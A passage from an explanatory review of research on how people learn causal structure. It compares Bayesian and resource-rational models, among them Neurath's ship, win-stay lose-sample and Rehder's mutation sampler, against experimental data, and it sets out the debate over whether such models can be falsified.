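In win-stay, lose-sample, the learner keeps its current graph with a probability equal to that of the latest result under that graph. If the learner has drawn the chain, switches A on, and sees B and C light, that probability is 0.82 × 0.82, so it keeps the chain 67% of the time. Otherwise it draws a new graph from the ideal posterior, based on every result so far. The new graph can be the same as the old one.

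Under this procedure, the learner's graph is at every point a random draw from the ideal posterior, even though the learner often does no calculation. But the learner has to remember every result in case it needs to redraw, and the procedure doesn't specify how to draw from a posterior over hundreds of graphs. Neurath's ship avoids both problems, but its answer can stay wrong for longer.

The three accounts predict different revisions. Win-stay, lose-sample predicts that people either change nothing or jump to a graph that may be quite different. Neurath's ship and the simple endorser predict many small revisions and few large ones. The table gives the average number of links changed per test by people, by simulated learners of each kind and by a learner that samples a fresh answer from the ideal posterior every time:

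| Participants | People | Neurath's ship | Simple endorser | Win-stay, lose-sample | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 people, three lights | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| 120 people, three lights | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.47 |
| 120 people, four lights | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.64 | 2.94 |
| Students, drawing stayed | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| Students, drawing disappeared | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 1.06 | 1.86 |

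The distribution of revision sizes favours the other two accounts, although win-stay, lose-sample has the closest average in four of the five rows. Among the 120 people, small revisions were common and larger ones steadily rarer. Simulated win-stay, lose-sample learners usually changed nothing, but there was a second peak at the large revisions typical of someone drawing a fresh graph.

People who answer at random also raise the human averages, because they change about two links per test on a three-light problem. The 79 people who clearly beat guessing changed 0.85 links on three-light problems and 1.4 on four-light ones, compared with 1.3 and 2.4 for the rest. These successful learners were closer to the Neurath's ship simulation, but with four lights they still changed more than twice as many links as it did. Bramley and colleagues note that they gave every simulated learner the same average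 search length of 1.5, and that varying this length between learners would produce more large revisions.

The students' predictions give separate, though weak, evidence that people hold one graph at a time. Before seeing each result, students said how likely each free light was to come on. Their predictions followed the graph they had just drawn more closely than the average over all graphs, weighted by the ideal posterior. The difference was reliable but small, and the predictions were noisy.

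### Which account fits whom

To compare the accounts person by person, Bramley and colleagues fitted six models to the drawings of 370 people, including the 139 from the earlier study. Besides the three shortcuts, they included an ideal learner with some noise in its answers, a learner that picks a random graph every time, and a version of Neurath's ship with w fixed at 0, which makes small random revisions and ignores the evidence. The table shows how many people each model fitted best:

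| Model | Earlier 139 | 120 online | 111 students | All 370 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-sample | 56 | 29 | 17 | 102 |
| Neurath's ship | 27 | 27 | 31 | 85 |
| Simple endorser | 13 | 30 | 37 | 80 |
| Small random revisions | 32 | 33 | 5 | 70 |
| Ideal learner with noise | 10 | 0 | 19 | 29 |
| Random graphs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Neurath's ship had the lowest total BIC, 93,381, ahead of the simple endorser at 94,326 and win-stay, lose-sample at 97,643. The noisy ideal learner was far behind, at about 120,700. Win-stay, lose-sample was the best-fitting model for the most individuals but came third overall because it fitted many of the others badly. Neurath's ship seldom fitted anyone very badly, because its two parameters let it represent both people who barely revise and people who revise a lot.

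Among the students, however, the simple endorser had a slightly lower total BIC than Neurath's ship and fitted more people best. The students it fitted got 75% of the pairs right, more than any other group in that experiment. In the 139-person study, the 56 people fitted by win-stay, lose-sample did especially well, at 85%, so the same shortcut did not describe good learners in both studies. Thirty of the 139 had a record of past tests on the screen, and everyone had twelve fairly reliable tests per problem, which makes it easier to reconsider the whole graph.

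To test whether their method could tell the models apart, Bramley and colleagues simulated learners that followed each model, with parameters fitted to real participants, and checked which model fitted each simulated learner best. The method picked the right model 74% to 82% of the time, depending on the experiment, compared with 17% by chance. It almost always classified simple endorsers and win-stay, lose-sample learners correctly, and it rarely misclassified other learners as Neurath's ship learners.

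The method often misclassified simulated learners that used Neurath's ship. In the first study, it assigned 72 of 139 to the model with small random revisions and only 50 to the correct one. In the students' task, it assigned 70 of 111 to the random-revision model and 23 to the correct one. It did best on the 120-person experiment, which included four-light problems, getting 82 of 120 right. When problems are easy or evidence is scarce, a learner that makes a few sensible revisions can look like one that makes a few random ones.

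The count of 85 people for Neurath's ship may be too low. In the 120-person experiment, the 33 people classified as making small random revisions got 55% of the pairs right, about the same as the Neurath's ship group. People who ignored the evidence could not have done that, so some of the 33 were probably using it to revise their graphs. In the other two experiments, people in this category scored 36%, close to guessing, so the label is probably accurate there.

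The noisy ideal learner was the best-fitting model for 29 people, but this result also needs careful interpretation. The ten from the first study averaged 14.0 pairs out of 15, so they made almost no errors for a shortcut to explain. The 19 students averaged 14.7 out of 21, close to an exact learner's 15.5. With three lights, some people may have been able to compare whole graphs. The model was not the best fit for any of the 120 online workers, who also had to learn four-light graphs.

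In the Neurath's ship model, the median search length across all participants in each experiment was between 1.2 and 1.8 repetitions, and the median w, which measures how strongly a learner favours the better option, was between 4 and 9. These values imply that people typically reconsidered one or two links and nearly always took the better option. But individual values of w ranged from near zero to values so high that the learner effectively never took the worse option.

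All of these models also depend on how the experimenters collected answers. Asking for a complete drawing after every test may encourage people to commit to one graph and adjust it. Bramley and colleagues cite work by Hogarth and Einhorn on a simpler task, in which people estimated the average of a series of numbers. When asked for an estimate after every number, people behaved as if they kept one value and shifted it part of the way towards each new number. When asked only at the end, they behaved as if they had stored several of the numbers and averaged them. People who drew a graph only once, after the last test, might likewise rely more on remembered results and less on revising one drawing.

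## When a departure from the benchmark is an error

In the first panel experiment, people got 9.0 of the 15 pairs right, while an ideal learner would have got 13.1 from the same test results. That gap is evidence of bad reasoning only if three further premises hold:

1. The person and the ideal learner start with the same expectations about the system.
2. They are trying to do the same thing.
3. Thinking costs nothing, so the person has no reason to stop short of the exact answer.

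If any of these fails, the person may have given a good answer to a different problem. Someone with a mistaken theory of how a system works can also draw sound inferences from a great deal of data and still end up with false beliefs about it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum call their own Bayesian framework "not strictly normative" for this reason.

### Expectations that people bring

Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, in *Bayes and blickets* (2011), told 60 students that some golf pencils contained "super lead", which a detector (a disguised coffee maker) could recognise. The students first tested pencils one at a time. Depending on the group, between one in six and five in six of these pencils were super. Then everyone saw the same evidence about two new pencils. A and B together set off the detector, and then A set it off alone. The right conclusion about B depends on how common super pencils are:

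| Share of super pencils | B before any test | After A and B together | After A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 17% | 55% | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 in 6 | 83% | 86% | 83% |

When pencils A and B succeed together, each becomes more likely to be a super pencil, especially where super pencils are rare. If A then succeeds alone, it accounts for the joint success, and the probability that B is a super pencil returns to its starting value. The students' average ratings correlated with these predictions at 0.97. The researchers set the model's prior to the share of super pencils that each group had seen, so they had no number to adjust.

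The right answer also depends on how reliable the learner expects the detector to be. In another experiment, 24 students saw A set off the detector, B fail to, and the two together set it off twice. Students who had learned that the detector was reliable rated B's chance of being super at 0.58 out of 10, while those who had seen super pencils sometimes fail rated it at 3.75. Both ratings are sensible. If the detector never errs, B's failure shows that it is not super. If the detector errs one time in ten and five pencils in six are super, the failure changes the odds from 5 to 1 in favour of B being super to 9 to 5 against, and the two joint successes then raise the probability to about 40%.

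Those students had acquired their expectations in the laboratory, whereas Lu, Yuille and colleagues, in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning* (2008), studied what people expect of an unfamiliar system. They asked 53 students how likely it was that various minerals caused or relieved headaches. A Bayesian model that treated all causal strengths as equally likely correlated with the ratings at 0.70, and a model that expected few, strong causes correlated at 0.92. They had tuned one number in the second model's prior on the same ratings, which inflates its correlation. Most of the improvement came from the expectation that a real cause is strong, which gave a correlation of 0.90 by itself.

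On the panel, the same expectation makes each trial in which C stays dark stronger evidence against a link, so a participant who quickly rules out a link may have interpreted the results correctly.

Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, measured people's expectations instead of proposing what they might be. Each participant saw how often a gene was on in 16 DNA fragments exposed to a protein and in 16 unexposed ones, then estimated the protein's strength and how often the gene came on without it. A computer used these two estimates to generate the next data set for the participant to judge, and this continued for 12 rounds. In theory, the original data gradually lose their influence, and the estimates come to reflect what the person expected from the start.

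People's final estimates of the strength of a protein that turns genes on were about 80 out of 100, whether the first data set came from a weak protein or a strong one. They expected a strong cause whether or not the background was also strong, whereas Lu and colleagues' "sparse and strong" prior favours one strong cause and one weak one. Yeung and Griffiths then collected judgements on 810 further data sets. Predictions from the measured prior differed from the average judgement by 13.5 points, compared with 16.7 for the uniform prior and 21.6 for the "sparse and strong" prior.

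The method recovers people's expectations only if they already update by Bayes' theorem and answer by sampling from the posterior. If someone habitually overestimates strengths when reading the charts, their answers would also drift towards high numbers, and the same habit would then help the "prior" predict their later answers.

An answer can be an error even when the learner's prior expectations explain it. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* describes a machine that could run on single blocks or only on combinations of blocks. Children and adults both thought at first that single blocks were more likely to work. After seeing evidence that the machine needed a combination, children were substantially better than adults at applying this to new blocks. A benchmark with a strong enough prior against combinations would make the adults look rational, even though children given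 the same evidence did better.

### What people are trying to do

In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues asked 74 students how strongly a protein turned on a gene. Suppose the gene is on in 12 of 16 DNA strands without the protein and in all 16 with it. Of 100 strands in which the gene is off, the protein would probably turn on nearly all, since no exposed strand stayed off. But the protein raised the share of strands with the gene on by only 25 percentage points, which is the right answer if the question is how much difference it made in this sample. Eight students consistently gave this second kind of answer. They may have misunderstood how causes combine, or they may have been answering the question about the difference in the sample.

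People may also want knowledge that will be useful later. Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, propose that people choose tests partly to learn how causes combine in general. They use the example of a child testing batteries in a simple circuit with a light. Say there are two batteries, each with an even chance of being good, and the child thinks it equally likely that one good battery is enough or that the light needs two. The two possible tests give this much information, in bits:

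| Test | About which batteries are good | About how many the light needs |
|---|---|---|
| One battery | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both batteries | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A child who cares only about these batteries should test both together, while one who mainly wants to understand such circuits should test one. A researcher who scored only the information about these batteries would give the second child a lower score. In experiments where people had to find which blocks activate a machine, Jiang and Lucas found that people readily carried what they had learned about how causes combine from one problem to the next. Participants' choices supported their model, which values information about both the specific causes and the general way they combine.

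This defence is weaker for the panel, because its instructions taught the rule for a single cause, each problem was separate, and the researchers paid people for correct pairs. Someone curious about the noise could reasonably run a few odd tests, but not draw a graph that the results contradict.

### The cost of an exact answer

Resource rationality drops the assumption that thinking is free. Instead of asking which answer is best, it asks which method of reaching an answer is best once time and memory have a price:

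net value of a method = expected reward − cost of the time and memory it uses

*Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes how Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply resource-rational analysis. The researcher works out the ideal solution, adds a limit on the mind's resources, finds the best method within that limit, and tests its predictions. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumed limits and tries again.

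Sampling is a good example of a method that can be worth its errors. After the two tests in the earlier worked example, the chain had a probability of 70%, and the other two graphs had 14% and 16%. A learner who can draw samples from these probabilities does as follows:

| Method | Chance of naming the right graph |
|---|---|
| Guess among the three graphs | 33% |
| Name one sampled graph | 53% |
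| Name the most common of three samples | 59% |
| Name the most probable graph | 70% |

The first sample raises the chance of choosing the right graph by 20 percentage points, and the next two together add only 6. If the right graph earns a dollar, the extra samples are worth drawing only when the person values the effort of drawing each one at less than about three cents. Stopping after one sample may therefore be a good use of effort, even though the person will often be wrong.

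Sampling also needs a cheap way to produce the samples, and editing one graph at a time, as in Neurath's ship, is one.

The answers that resource rationality is meant to explain can't also serve as the evidence for it. The most convincing evidence would be that people change their methods in the direction a researcher predicted when the required effort or time, or the reward, changes. Coenen and colleagues' experiments come close, since people chose more discriminating tests after the easy strategy had forced them to guess, and relied more on the easy strategy under time pressure. Even better evidence would be an estimate of effort or time from one task that predicted what the same people did in another.

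The good fit of a shortcut is much weaker evidence. Bramley and colleagues present their algorithm as resource-rational, and most people's drawings looked more like small revisions than exact inference. But they estimated the number of revisions from the drawings themselves. To show that one or two revisions is the best number, they would have needed a separate measure of how much effort a revision takes. Without it, we can't tell from the fit whether a person stops at the right moment or too soon. Low accuracy by itself can't tell us either, because any shortcut predicts some errors.

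The effort of remembering can't fully explain why people give older results too little weight, because people who had every past result on the screen still did so.

A newer experiment has similar problems. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people learned how the properties of flasks affected an outcome, and they chose how finely to observe that outcome. They picked medium detail on 43% of decisions, fine on 38% and coarse on 19%. Medium detail is also the best choice under the paper's model, because it is enough to reach the goals without adding too much noise. People who used it more reached more goals, but the paper reports this only as an association, and better learners might have preferred medium detail.

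### Can any behaviour be made to look rational?

A participant who adds a direct link from A to C to the chain A→B→C may expect systems to have many links, may have drawn extra links because the researchers paid by the pair, or may have found controlled tests too much trouble. Each explanation makes the answer rational, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the answer has explained very little.

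Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian just-so stories in cognitive psychology and neuroscience*, argued that Bayesian models in psychology are unfalsifiable because researchers can alter the priors, likelihoods and rewards in many arbitrary ways to fit the data. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build these models and had not compared the framework with specific alternatives. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis complained that it was not always clear what the models explain beyond the claim that people perform close to the optimum.

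Research on causal learning provides evidence for both sides. The pencil experiment used a prior fixed in advance, and its predictions could have failed. A follow-up also tested the rival idea that people use strict logic and fall back on how common super pencils are when logic can't decide. Super pencils were rare, and 20 students saw A and B set off the detector together, then A and C. Logic can't determine whether any one of these pencils is super, so the rival idea predicts the same low rating for all three. The students rated A at 6.7 out of 10 and the other two at 3.4. Bayes' theorem gives 88% and 27%, so the students' ratings moved in the right directions but stayed closer to the middle of the scale.

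The "sparse and strong" prior was falsifiable, and it did fail a test. When Yeung and Griffiths searched for the setting of the prior that best fitted their data, they found one that was almost uniform, so little of the original proposal remained. But they replaced it with another Bayesian prior, and no result in their experiments could have counted against Bayesian updating itself. Holyoak and Lu (2011), in *What the Bayesian framework has contributed to understanding cognition*, defend the approach by crediting progress on causal learning largely to comparisons among rival Bayesian models. Their defence works for the individual models but does not answer the charge against the framework.

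The choice of task can also determine how rational people look. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises this problem alongside the choice of model. White's study and Deverett and Kemp's used the same five-variable structures, but running only one would have given a researcher a very different view of people from running only the other.

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, object to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, without saying how the mind or brain produces it. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, reply that nobody does this, and that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms and compare many models. Saying that nobody holds this view goes too far, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum had said in 2009 that they were not seeking a mechanistic explanation.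 But the point about algorithms and model comparison is fair to the later work on causal graphs, where Neurath's ship and its rivals are all proposals about mechanism.

### When only the average is Bayesian

Suppose an ideal learner gives a 70% probability that the causal graph is a chain. If 70 out of 100 people are certain that it is a chain and the other 30 are certain that it isn't, their average belief matches the ideal learner's, but no individual's belief does.

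Some of the evidence comes from pooled answers, which may not describe individual learners. In one experiment by the researchers who ran the pencil study, 16 four-year-olds sorted blocks into those that could activate a machine and those that couldn't. The researchers took the share of children who chose an answer as a measure of how probable the children thought it was. Yeung and Griffiths likewise combined four final judgements from each participant into a single prior for the whole group. The strength judgements had a standard deviation of about 33 points around their mean of 80, so this prior may describe few of the participants.

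One reply is that each person may draw an answer from their own posterior, which would also produce the right average. Researchers can test this, because someone who is sampling should sometimes change their answer after seeing new evidence, while someone who is simply certain will not.

Fitting each person separately is a stricter test, and the exact learner does badly on it. Even with noise added to its answers, it was the best model for only 29 of the 370 people in the panel studies. The objection therefore holds against the claim that individuals carry out exact inference, but not against the claim that they approximate it.

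### Breaking independence in graphs people already know

Teaching people the graph removes most of the uncertainty about what they believe. In the common cause B←A→C, A screens off B from C, so on the panel C would light 82% of the time with A on, whether or not B is on. But people tend to think C is more likely when B is also on. Rehder (2024), in the supplement to *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, calls these errors pervasive for common causes, and his participants also made them with chains.

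One defense of the participants is that they added something to the graph. For example, A might connect to both of its wires through a single switch that fails one time in ten, while each wire works eight times in nine when the switch does. Each link still works 80% of the time overall. With A on and ignoring background activity, C now lights 89% of the time if B is on but only 44% if B is off, because a failed switch is more likely when B is off. People who suspect a shared fault are right to break the independence rule. But without independent evidence that participants suspect one, this is the kind of adjustable explanation that Bowers and Davis criticize.

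Rehder's own explanation is a sampling model called the mutation sampler. In this model, a person starts from a state in which causes and effects agree, such as everything on or everything off. They change one variable at a time, favouring more probable states, and judge probabilities from the states they have passed through. If they stop early, the starting states count for too much. For example, if a fifth of the states a person considers with A on are surplus copies of "everything on", they will judge C to be 86% likely when B is on and 82% likely when B is off.

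Rehder compared the sampler with exact inference using a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, so lower is better:

| Graph taught | Exact inference | Mutation sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 124.5 | 115.9 |
| Chain | 135.9 | 129.4 |
| Common effect | 138.4 | 130.3 |

The sampler's advantage held over a wide range of assumed causal strengths and numbers of steps. Exact inference did better only when the assumed links were strong and the sampler took few steps.

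If the sampling model is right, people who break the independence rule give the wrong probability for the graph they learned, but their method would get closer to the right one with more steps. Rehder estimated the number of steps from people's answers, so the model's fit doesn't show that stopping there was the best use of their effort.
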